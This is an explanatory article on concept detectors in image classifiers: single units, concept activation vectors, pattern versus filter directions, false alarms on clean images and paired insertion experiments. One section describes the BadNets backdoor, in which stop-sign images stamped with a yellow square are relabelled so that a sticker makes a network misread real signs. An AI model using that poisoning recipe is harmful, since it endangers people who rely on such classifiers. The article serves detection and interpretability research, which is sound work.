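# How concept detectors in image classifiers respond to backdoor triggers and unusual clean images

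## Concept detectors, planted triggers and clean images

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as kinds of road sign or skin lesion. It computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, some of which rise when a particular thing is in the picture. A concept detector is a unit in the network, or a combination of units, whose output people read as evidence that the picture contains a concept such as a ruler, a watermark or an attacker's sticker. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, proposed ranking medical images by the outputs of such detectors, so that human annotators could look first at the images most likely to contain an artifact, a visual feature that isn't part of the object the network should classify.

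Suppose a detector for a small yellow square is run on two photographs of stop signs. The first has the square pasted onto the sign. The second is unedited and has a yellow taxi behind the sign. Both score 1.8. The first score may be a correct detection and the second a false alarm caused by the taxi's yellow paint. But the second photograph might also show a real yellow square sticker on the sign, in which case the detector is right and the picture's "no square" label is wrong. The score doesn't show whether the classifier's answer depends on the square in either picture.

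### From pixels to one number

Most work on this subject uses convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds an offset and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where a₀ is the image, wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and offsets of layer i, and φ is typically a function that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs aᵢ are the layer's activations. In a convolutional layer each neuron receives input from only a small region of the previous layer, and all the neurons in a channel share one set of weights, known as a filter. A channel's output is therefore a map of how strongly the same local pattern occurs at each position.

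The network that Gu and colleagues used for handwritten digits is small enough to describe layer by layer. Its input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. Sixteen filters produce sixteen maps of 24 by 24, which are reduced to 12 by 12 by averaging each block of four neighbouring values. A second layer of 32 filters produces 32 maps of 8 by 8, which are averaged down to 4 by 4 in the same way. Two further layers, which have no maps, turn the result into ten class probabilities. In larger networks, the early channels mostly detect colours and textures, while detectors for objects and their parts appear towards the end.

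It is convenient for a detector to have one number per channel, usually the average or the maximum of the channel's map. The choice can change which image scores higher. Suppose a pasted square drives two positions in an 8-by-8 map to 10 and leaves the other 62 at zero, giving a maximum of 10 and an average of about 0.3. Suppose also that an untouched picture of a pale yellow wall produces 0.5 at every position, so its maximum and average are both 0.5. The image with the pasted square scores 20 times as high as the wall by the maximum, but lower by the average.

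### Units and directions

The simplest detector is a single unit, meaning one neuron or one channel with its map. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) described a systematic way to find such units. They ran networks on a large collection of images labelled, mostly at the pixel level, for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each channel, they found the activation level that only 0.5 per cent of all positions exceeded and marked the positions above it. They then divided the overlap between the marked area and each labelled concept's area by the union of the two, and counted the unit as a detector if the result exceeded 0.04. This cutoff is low, since nearly 96 per cent of the combined area can lie outside the overlap, but marking so few positions also keeps the score low for any large object.

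*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives a better idea of how good one unit can be. The network it describes learned to recognise scenes, including runways and hangars, and never received a label for airplanes, yet its unit 150 responded to them. On a separate set of photographs, classifying everything with a peak activation above 23.4 as an airplane gave 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on other objects. By that measure, even this unusually clear detector erred on about one image in seven. The choice of threshold also changes what a unit appears to detect. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes one unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses, both of which respond to the colour brown when the threshold is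 looser.

Single units are imperfect concept detectors because several may respond to the same concept, and one may respond to several unrelated concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), which uses a whole layer instead. To compute a CAV, an analyst runs images that show the concept and random images through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the images with the concept. For one class, Kim and colleagues found 30 pictures per concept sufficient. A CAV taken from classifier weights in this way is called a filter CAV. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern CAV, which can point in a different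 direction. For a yes/no label, it is the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

Either way, the score of an image x is

s(x) = v·a(x) + b

where a(x) stands for the activations at the chosen layer, v for the CAV and b for an offset. The dot product multiplies each activation by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. A single unit fits the same formula, with a one in its own place in v and zeros everywhere else.

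An invented example with three channels, for yellow, square corners and foliage, shows how the two stop sign photographs can get the same score. Let the weights v be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the bias b be −3. The photograph with the pasted square has activations (4, 3, 1), which gives 2.4 + 2.4 − 3 = 1.8. The photograph with the taxi has activations (8, 0, 2), which gives 4.8 + 0 − 3 = 1.8. The taxi photograph's higher yellow activation makes up for its lack of square corners, and the two cases can't be told apart from the score alone.

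Implementations compute a(x) differently. Kim and colleagues give every position of every channel its own entry, so a layer of width w, height h and c channels becomes a vector of w × h × c numbers. A CAV built this way can depend on location. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed in *Explaining Explainability* that a CAV trained for stripes on the left of an image can be distinct from a CAV for stripes in general. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues instead use only the maximum of each channel, which discards position.

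### What counts as a high score

The linear classifier behind a CAV labels images that score above zero "concept" and those that score below zero "no concept". Training set that boundary to suit one set of examples, and it may not suit other images. The size of a score is not much more informative, because scores from different detectors can't be compared directly. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke trained classifiers for 148 concepts and found that each separated its training examples perfectly. When a classifier does this, its weights, and therefore its scores, can grow without limit unless the analyst adds a penalty on large weights, so the researchers kept only the direction of each vector.

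It makes more sense to compare a score with the scores of other images. Suppose the yellow-square detector gives four images with the square scores of 2.6, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4, and five untouched images scores of 1.8, 0.2, −0.5, −1.0 and −1.4. Which images it flags then depends on the threshold chosen.

| Threshold | Images with the square above it | Untouched images above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
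| 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |

Thresholds are often set at a quantile, the level below which a given share of scores falls. Four of the five untouched images score 0.2 or less, so a threshold just above 0.2 flags the top fifth of them. A threshold set at the same quantile in any other group would also flag a fifth of the images, whatever they contained. The 0.5 per cent rule in *Network Dissection* works the same way, since every channel has a top 0.5 per cent, even if it detects nothing anyone could name.

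AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn image with the concept outscores a randomly drawn image without it, with ties counting half. Here, four images with the concept and five without it form twenty pairs. The image scoring 2.6 outscores all five images without the concept, the one scoring 1.8 outscores four and ties with one, and the other two outscore four each. The AUC is therefore 17.5/20, or 0.875, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Changing the offset b moves every threshold but does not change the AUC.

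A detector can have an excellent AUC even when most of the images it flags are false alarms. For example, if 10 images with the square all score above 99 per cent of 10,000 images without it, the AUC is at least 0.99. But a threshold at that 99 per cent level also flags about 100 images without the square, so fewer than one in ten flagged images has it. Average precision drops when images without the concept rank near the top, which is a good reason to report it alongside AUC, as Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues do.

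### Response, presence and use

All of this concerns whether the detector responds. Whether the concept is in the image is a separate question, which one answers by looking at the picture or by having inserted the concept oneself. Nicolson and colleagues also distinguish between a layer representing a concept and the classifier using it in prediction. This distinction matters because a layer can carry a clear signal for rulers that the later layers do not use.

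Testing whether a network uses a concept detector requires changing the detector and measuring the effect. Bau, Zhu and colleagues forced units to output zero and measured how the network's accuracy changed. When they removed the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes hardly changed.

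For CAVs the standard test is TCAV, or testing with CAVs, from the same work by Kim and colleagues. It takes the activations of an image, shifts them by a very small step along the CAV and records whether the output for class k rises or falls. In symbols the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x))·v

where hₖ is the function that turns the layer's activations into the output for class k, and ∇ denotes its gradient. The TCAV score is a share of images:

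TCAV = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

If the "zebra" output rises along the stripes direction for eight out of ten zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. A barely measurable rise counts as much as a large one. Even a random set of pictures yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random images and keep the result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

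Researchers tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on captions they could measure independently. They trained each network to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with captions written into them, and varied the share of wrong captions from network to network. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had relied on the text. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture whatever the share of wrong captions, while for cucumbers this varied. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

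When TCAV is used to study artifacts, any fault in the CAV affects the score. If the vector for the yellow square also encodes yellow in general, the score mixes the two effects. The score is also based on a derivative, which describes the effect of a tiny change in the activations, whereas pasting in a sticker may change them a lot. Published scores are not always comparable, because Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues compute them over images that contain the concept, while Kim and colleagues use all images of the class.

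### Triggers, Clever Hans artifacts and clean images

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants during training so that the network assigns any image containing it to a class the attacker chose. To plant triggers in a road-sign detector, Gu and colleagues copied training images of stop signs, added a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower to each copy, and relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The resulting networks did about as well on ordinary images as a network trained without the altered images, but they classified over 90 per cent of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes attacks whose triggers, unlike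 these, people cannot perceive, and one in which a second model generates the trigger.

A Clever Hans artifact also teaches the network a shortcut, but the training labels are correct. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading its examiner's body language. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference with coloured digits. In the Clever Hans version, blue digits occur in only one class and keep their true label, so both shape and colour indicate the right answer. In the backdoor version, blue digits come from all the other classes and carry the target class's label, so their shapes contradict the label and only the colour can account for it. Anders and colleagues therefore expect the backdoor to override the valid features, and the Clever Hans artifact to have a much weaker effect.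 They also applied a backdoor-detection method to both kinds of data.

Clever Hans artifacts usually get into a dataset by accident, as when band-aids appear next to harmless skin lesions. Researchers also insert them on purpose so they can measure them. In experiments, the difference between such an artifact and a backdoor is whether the labels are changed. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, created one of each using computer-generated images of birds. For the backdoor, they added a green box to 33 per cent of the training images of one class and switched those images' labels to the other class. For the Clever Hans artifact, they added various background objects to half the images of one class out of ten and left the labels unchanged.

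In this literature, a clean image is one that nobody has tampered with, and it may still contain the feature that a detector is meant to find. Gu and colleagues could rule this out for their digits because the corner where they put the trigger was dark in every original image. Such a check is seldom possible with photographs. When Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues looked at high-scoring images that were not labeled as containing a ruler or a pacemaker, they found that some did contain one. Other clean images don't contain the artifact but are still unusual, because their activations or scores lie far from those of most clean images. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to treat hurdles as a sign of horses. The direction for hurdles is related to the one for stripes, so a photograph of a zebra can be unusual in this way without containing a hurdle.

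## Why a linear detector can score an image high without the concept

A photograph of a zebra can score high for hurdles because a linear detector adds up all the activation along its direction, whatever in the picture produced it. The effect is easier to follow with the activations split into two parts:

a(x) = t·h + d(x)

Here t is 1 if the concept is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, and the vector h, the signal, is the change that the concept causes in the activations. The distractor d(x) is everything else, including other objects in the scene as well as noise. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

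s(x) = t(v·h) + v·d(x) + b

In a picture without the concept, t is zero, so the first term vanishes and the score depends on v·d(x). An image whose distractors lie along v can therefore score as high as one that shows the concept. The split is a simplification because it assumes that the concept shifts the activations by the same amount in every picture, whereas a real sticker also hides whatever is behind it. It is still enough to work out which clean images a detector will flag, which depends on how the analyst computes v.

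### Two ways to compute the direction

The pattern CAV comes from a regression that predicts the activations from the concept label. Pahde and colleagues, in *Navigating Neural Space*, look for the vectors h and b that minimise

‖A − thᵀ − 1bᵀ‖

where A is a table with one row of activations per image, t is the column of labels and 1 is a column of ones. This splits into a separate regression for each activation, and the solution is

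h_pat = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

Suppose the label is 1 for images that show the concept and 0 for the rest, and a share p of the images shows it. The covariance between the label and the activations is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The label's variance is p(1 − p), so dividing the covariance by the variance leaves the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it.

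A distractor unrelated to the label has the same expected average in both groups, so it cancels out of the difference, though only approximately when the number of images is limited. If the distractor has a variance of 1 and each group has 50 images, its entry in the pattern will typically be off by about 0.2. A distractor correlated with the label, such as scenery that often surrounds the concept, stays in the pattern however many images there are.

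The filter CAV comes from the reverse regression, which predicts the label from the activations. In one common version, ridge regression, it minimises

‖t − Ah − 1b‖² + λ‖h‖²

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Logistic regression and support vector machines, the most common choice for CAVs, count errors differently but also look for weights that separate the groups. When both groups are Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together, the best separating weights are proportional to

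Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept. The difference of the means is the pattern, so the filter is the pattern multiplied by Σ⁻¹. If all the activations vary equally and independently, this changes only the length of the vector. Otherwise it usually changes the direction too. A very large ridge penalty brings the filter back towards the pattern, which is one reason why two analysts with the same images can end up with different filters.

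### Why the best weights include distractors

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ can put a large weight on an activation that carries no information about the concept. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why with two measurements of brain activity. The first contains the signal of interest and a strong heartbeat, and the second contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second measurement gets as much weight as the first, although it would be useless by itself. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example where the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women. Correcting for sex makes the diagnosis more accurate, even if the disease is equally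 common in both.

A measurement that doesn't help separate the groups by itself can even get the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two groups have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between them. The channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Individually, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second 0.04. With the best possible weights, (1, 2), the weighted sum of the two channels has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

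Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general formula for two features of which only the first depends on the label. If the noise in them has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights are proportional to

(1, −c·s₁/s₂)

The second weight is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that this weight can also be arbitrarily large compared with the first, because s₂ may be far smaller than s₁. The largest weights in a filter CAV therefore don't reliably show which units respond to the concept. Removing units to see which ones matter doesn't solve the problem, because setting the second weight to zero makes the predictions worse, as Wilming and colleagues show.

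Haufe and colleagues describe the filter as a compromise. It should point along the pattern to amplify the signal, but it should also be as close as possible to perpendicular to the strongest distractors to suppress the noise. It can't do both when the signal and the distractors overlap.

### Two clean images and two false alarms

An invented example with two activations shows the effect on individual images. Clean images average (0, 0), and the concept adds (1, 0). Within each group, both activations have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The first activation might rise with either yellow squares or bright light, and the second only with bright light.

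The pattern is the difference of the means, (1, 0). For the filter, the inverse of the covariance matrix is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, −0.8)/0.36, and dropping the common factor leaves (1, −0.8). With no offset, the scores are as follows.

| Image | Activations | Filter score | Pattern score |
|---|---|---|---|
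| Average image with the concept | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Average clean image | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First unusual clean image | (0, −1.5) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Second unusual clean image | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The clean image at (0, −1.5) outscores the average concept image on the filter, while the pattern gives it the score of an average clean image. Its second activation is low, so the correlation predicts a first activation of 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2. The actual value is 0, and the difference of 1.2 is the filter score. The filter therefore gives a false positive when the activations depart from their usual relationship. The pattern uses only the first activation, so it flags the very bright picture at (1.5, 1.5), where both activations are high. That picture is not very unusual, since about 29 per cent of clean images lie at least as far from the average when the correlation is taken into account,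 compared with about 4 per cent for the image at (0, −1.5).

Overall, the filter separates the groups better. The concept raises the average score by 1 on both detectors, but the standard deviation within a group is 0.6 for the filter and 1 for the pattern. For Gaussian groups the AUC is

AUC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. This gives about 0.88 for the filter and 0.76 for the pattern. With the threshold at 1, both detectors catch half of the images with the concept. Out of 1,000 clean images, the filter flags about 48 and the pattern about 159, but only 29 of these are the same images. Each detector has its own false alarms, and even the better one flags about 19 images that the other would have passed.

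Adding the concept to any picture in this example raises both scores by 1. A detector can therefore respond to every insertion with the same increase and still produce many false alarms and misses. For example, pasting the square into a clean picture with activations (0, 1.5) changes them to (1, 1.5) and raises the filter score from −1.2 to −0.2, which is still below the score of an average clean image.

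The filter can also lose its advantage if the correlation changes. Suppose photographs from another camera produce activations that still have a variance of 1 but are no longer correlated. Subtracting the second activation now adds noise instead of removing it, and the filter's AUC falls to about 0.71, while the pattern's stays at 0.76. In this example, the pattern is the better detector whenever the correlation is below 0.4.

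Whether to use the pattern or the filter depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who needs to know where in the brain a function originates, with a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, which only has to read the patient's mental state accurately. Pahde and colleagues make a similar distinction for images. They recommend the pattern for work that needs the concept's direction, such as TCAV, but accept that a filter may be better for deciding whether a concept is present. Flagging images depends on that decision, so the pattern's more accurate direction does not guarantee fewer false alarms.

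*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) applies several methods of whitening, which removes the correlations between features, to a two-feature example like the one above. For detection, whitening the data first does not let the analyst avoid the choice, because whitening followed by a difference of means gives every image the same score as the original filter, apart from a constant factor. The pattern of the whitened data is the old filter in different coordinates, so it has the same false alarms.

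### Changing the scale and turning the noise

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on simulated data with two activations. As in the example above, the concept added (1, 0), but the noise was initially independent and equally strong in both directions. They then changed the data without changing the concept's direction and checked whether the CAVs still pointed in that direction.

In the first experiment, Pahde and colleagues multiplied the first activation by 1,000. They proved that this divides the matching weight by 1,000 in logistic regression without a penalty. Suppose random variation in the sample had produced a filter of (1, 0.05), which is about 3 degrees from the concept's direction, (1, 0). After the multiplication, the filter would be (0.001, 0.05), about 89 degrees away. Putting the activations on a common scale before fitting the classifier would prevent this, but Pahde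 and colleagues note that analysts commonly skip that step.

The smaller weight exactly offsets the larger activation, so every image keeps its old score and the false alarms stay the same. But the filter now points almost at a right angle to the concept. This causes problems when someone moves activations along the CAV, as in TCAV, because most of the movement is in a direction unrelated to the concept.

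The pattern, by contrast, stretches along with the activations, so it still matches the change that the concept causes. Pahde and colleagues call this invariance to scaling. But the pattern's scores can change a great deal. If the pattern were (1, 1), multiplying the first activation by 1,000 would turn it into (1,000, 1). In terms of the original activations, the score would change from a₁ + a₂ to 1,000,000a₁ + a₂, and the first activation would determine almost every false alarm.

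For the second experiment, Pahde and colleagues added noise along a line and rotated the line through different angles. The noise had the direction (sin τ, cos τ), on top of the independent noise with variance σ². With the first weight fixed at 1, they showed that the second weight that makes the score vary least is

w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

At τ = 45° and σ² = 0.125, the two activations have a correlation of 0.8 and w₂ is −0.8, as in the worked example. At 0° and 90°, w₂ is zero. At 90°, the added noise lies along the concept's direction, and the second activation contains nothing that could cancel it.

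The proof that classifiers favour such weights starts from the fact that the second activation has the same mean in both groups. Changing w₂ therefore affects only the spread of the scores, not the gap between the groups' averages. For logistic regression, a smaller spread with the same gap improves the expected fit to the labels. For support vector machines, which maximise the empty margin between the groups, Pahde and colleagues prove a similar result for large enough samples, assuming a straight line can separate the groups perfectly. The pattern pointed in the concept's direction at every angle.

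A larger simulation had 1,024 activations, one of which carried the concept. The researchers added rotated noise and 100 distractor signals in randomly chosen places. The pattern again stayed close to the true direction, while the rotated noise pulled the support vector machine's filter away from it. In other two-dimensional runs, the filter also changed with the random seed once the groups overlapped. All these simulations favour the pattern by design, because they satisfy its assumption that the concept adds a fixed vector to noise unrelated to the label. Tests on real networks, in which the researchers inserted artifacts into images, are stronger evidence.

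Pahde and colleagues also used simulated data to show how a poor direction affects TCAV. Their classifier had weights (1, −1), and the concept added (1, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, so the concept has no effect on the output, and the correct TCAV score is 0.5. With the pattern, the measured sensitivity was zero at every noise angle, but with the filter it depended on the angle. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so even a slight error in the direction makes the sensitivity positive for all images or negative for all. The TCAV score is then 1 or 0 instead of 0.5.

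### More features than units

Most of the examples so far have involved one concept and two activations. Real layers have far more activations, but they may have to represent even more features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trace to work by Olah and colleagues in 2020, networks do this by giving features directions that are nearly perpendicular. An n-dimensional space has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

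Suppose a layer with two units represents three features: a yellow square along (1, 0), foliage along (0, 1) and a taxi along (0.6, 0.8). On the square's pattern, (1, 0), a taxi of strength 3 scores 1.8, the same as a square of strength 1.8. If the training images contain many taxis, the filter shifts towards (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the taxi's direction and so gives taxis a score of zero. But foliage now lowers the score. A picture with a square of strength 1 and foliage of strength 2 scores 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and a clean picture with less foliage than usual scores above the clean average.

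In a layer with n units, a linear detector can be perpendicular to, and so ignore, at most n − 1 independent directions. If the other features' directions span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so any working detector must respond to something besides its concept.

In a large layer, each of these overlaps may be tiny. Two random unit vectors in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.044 in size. An unrelated feature of strength 1 would hardly change the score, but one of strength 25 could raise it by about 1.1, more than the concept itself at strength 1. This would explain why a detector that works well on ordinary clean images might give false alarms on clean images with extreme activations. Training can reduce the filter's overlap with features that varied in the training images, but not with features that were missing from them, such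 as stripes when a hurdle detector is trained without zebras.

Small training sets add to the problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each classifier on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, in a layer with far more activations than training images. Many directions then separate the training images perfectly, but they can flag different clean images. The researchers found that the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, significantly affected which direction they got.

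Units that respond to several features cause the same kind of false alarm more directly. If a unit responds equally to yellow squares and taxis, you can't tell from its activation alone which one is in the picture. A second unit that responds only to taxis can help. The taxi plays the same role as the heartbeat in the earlier example, and the best weights are (1, −1), which subtract the second unit's activation from the first's. This cancels the taxi's effect as long as taxis drive both units equally. An unusual taxi that drives the first unit to 4 and the second to only 2 still scores 2, even with no yellow square in the image.

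Researchers don't yet know how well superposition describes image classifiers. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite studies in which single units often match concepts people recognise, and another that found them no easier to interpret than random directions. The argument about false alarms doesn't depend on the answer, because it requires only that some feature in a clean image has a direction that overlaps with the detector's.

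### Concepts as regions

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) represents a concept as a region of activation space instead of a direction, so it doesn't assume that a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. Using a region would not help in the worked example above, because the best boundary between two Gaussian groups with the same covariance is a straight line.

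A region helps when the network represents the concept differently in different settings. Suppose images with the concept cluster tightly around (3, 0) and (0, 3), and images without it around (0, 0) and (3, 3), with equal numbers in each cluster. Both groups then average (1.5, 1.5), so the pattern is zero and no straight line separates them. Two small circles around the concept clusters separate the groups easily.

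Unlike a region, a linear detector can score an image higher the further its activations lie along v, even if no training image was near it. A clean image at (8, 0) would score high on any linear detector whose score rises with the first activation, but it lies well outside both circles. Regions have this advantage only if they close around the training examples, and a clean image whose activations land inside one is still a false alarm. Where features share units, an image without the concept can even produce exactly the same activations as one with it, and no detector that sees only that layer can tell the two apart.

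Insertion tests are harder to interpret for a detector based on a region than for a linear one. When the concept adds h, a linear detector's score changes by v·h wherever the image started, but whether the image ends up inside a region depends on its starting point. In the example with two circles, adding (3, 0) to an image at (0, 0) moves it into the region, but adding the same vector to an image at (0, 3) moves it to (3, 3), which is outside.

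## Measuring responses to artifacts inserted into images

The examples so far assume that a concept adds a known vector, h, to the activations of every image. In a real network, nobody knows h in advance, and it may differ from image to image. Researchers can measure it by comparing the network's activations on the same image with and without an inserted artifact.

### The paired experiment

The procedure has six steps.

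1. Choose an image xᵢ⁻ that does not contain the artifact.
2. Copy it and insert the artifact into the copy, xᵢ⁺, leaving the rest of the picture alone.
3. Run both versions through the network and record their activations at one layer.
4. Subtract one set of activations from the other: hᵢ = a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻).
5. Repeat this for many images, and for every layer of interest.
6. Compute the detector's score for each version and plot the scores with and without the artifact as two distributions.

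*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues) treats hᵢ as the true concept direction for image i and judges CAVs by how closely they match it. Inserting the artifact changes a linear detector's score by v·hᵢ, and the offset b cancels.

The invented scores below continue the yellow-square example. An analyst has pasted the square into each of the five untouched photographs.

| Photograph | Score before | Score after | Change |
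|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| E | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Adding the square raises all five scores, by 1.76 on average. The increase is small in photograph E because the square covers part of a yellow car that had already raised the score. Photograph E without the square scores as high as photograph C with it, and the AUC is 0.90, so the analyst needs the distributions of scores with and without the square as well as the change in each photograph.

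Pairing works because both versions show the same scene. With the activations split into signal and distractors as before, the subtraction gives

hᵢ = h + d(xᵢ⁺) − d(xᵢ⁻)

If the insertion doesn't disturb anything else, the last two terms cancel in every pair. In two separate groups of images, they cancel only on average, which left a typical error of about 0.2 in the earlier example with 50 images per group. With 50 pairs in which the insertion randomly shifts the distractor by about 0.2, the error is about 0.03.

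Pairing helps even more when other content often appears with the concept. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) give the example of beards and neckties in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The two often occur together in pictures of men, so their CAVs point in similar directions. Adding a necktie to a picture of someone without a beard would separate the effect of the necktie from that of the beard.

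Clever Hans artifacts cause the same problem because they occur in only one or a few classes. If all the images with a timestamp show melanomas and the images without it show every kind of lesion, the difference between the two groups' means includes melanoma features as well as the timestamp. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore recommends normally taking both groups from the same class. Pairs meet this condition automatically and also match on unrecorded properties, such as the camera.

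To compare a CAV with the measured changes, Pahde and colleagues average the cosine similarity over n images:

alignment = (1/n) × Σ cos(v, hᵢ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A CAV can reach an average cosine of 1 only if the artifact changes every image's activations in the same direction. If one image changes along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), the highest average cosine comes from a CAV along (0.8, 0.4), which has a cosine of about 0.89 with each. A moderate alignment may therefore mean the CAV is poor, or that no single direction describes the artifact well.

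### Why the same artifact has different effects

One cause of this variation is the non-linear function in each layer. Suppose a unit outputs zero when its input is negative and outputs the input unchanged otherwise, and that the yellow square adds 3 to the input. In a photograph where the input was −2, the square raises the output from 0 to 1. In another where the input was 1, it raises the output from 1 to 4. The same square therefore changes this unit's output three times as much in the second photograph.

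These differences build up from layer to layer, so a direction measured at one layer doesn't transfer exactly to the next. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs in different layers consistent if, for every image, adding the first CAV at the earlier layer has exactly the same effect on the later layer as adding the second CAV there. They argue that CAVs generally fail this condition, which they tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on Elements, a set of synthetic images in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of each object. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers, because a result from one layer may not describe the whole network.

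The best layer also depends on the artifact. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues trained filter CAVs at different layers of the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50, and used them to rank unseen test images. They inserted some of the artifacts, including timestamps, a brightness increase and a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view. Others, such as rulers and pacemakers, were already in the images. Only CAVs from layers near the output, where object detectors tend to appear, could detect pacemakers.

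The researchers also used CAVs to locate inserted artifacts. Middle layers worked better for timestamps, and earlier layers worked better for the microscope circle. The best layer for locating an artifact was not always the best for ranking images. In the ranking test, CAVs generally did better than the best single unit, even though the researchers chose that unit using labelled validation images.

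Pooling, the step that reduces each channel's map to one number, affects the size of the measured response. For example, a pasted square might raise two positions in a 14 by 14 map from 0 to 5. If the rest of the map is zero, the maximum rises by 5. If something else in the picture already produces a 4, the maximum rises by only 1, and if something produces a 6, it doesn't rise at all. The average rises by 10/196, or about 0.05, in all three cases. Maximum pooling can therefore give a much larger response to a small artifact than average pooling does, but the size of that response depends on what else is in the picture.

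Average pooling is also more sensitive to the artifact's size. A larger square that raises the values at 20 positions instead of two increases the average by 0.51, ten times as much as before, but has the same effect on the maximum. In a real network, a larger square may also activate different units, so an experiment with one size of square can't show how a detector would respond to other sizes.

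Position matters most when the analyst keeps a separate entry for each place in the map instead of pooling. Suppose the square appears equally often in four places and changes a different set of entries in each. The average change then has a cosine of only 0.5 with the change in any one image, even if the network responds identically in all four places. Pooling over the map removes this effect if the response doesn't vary with position, which convolutional networks don't guarantee. Nicolson and colleagues used their position-dependent CAVs to test whether a network's sensitivity to stripes depends on where the stripes are.

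### Timestamps, brightness and bird parts

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues used three sets of images in which they controlled the concept. The first was ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. They wrote a timestamp over 1 per cent of the melanoma images, which made the networks more likely to use timestamps as a sign of melanoma. At most about 250 images had a timestamp added.

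The second set contained 12,611 X-rays of children's hands. The task was to assign each X-ray to one of five age groups, and the researchers brightened 20 per cent of the images in the 92 to 137 month group. Brightness is a useful contrast to a timestamp because it isn't confined to one part of the image. It is also harder to think of as a fixed addition to the image, since a pixel that is already white can't get brighter.

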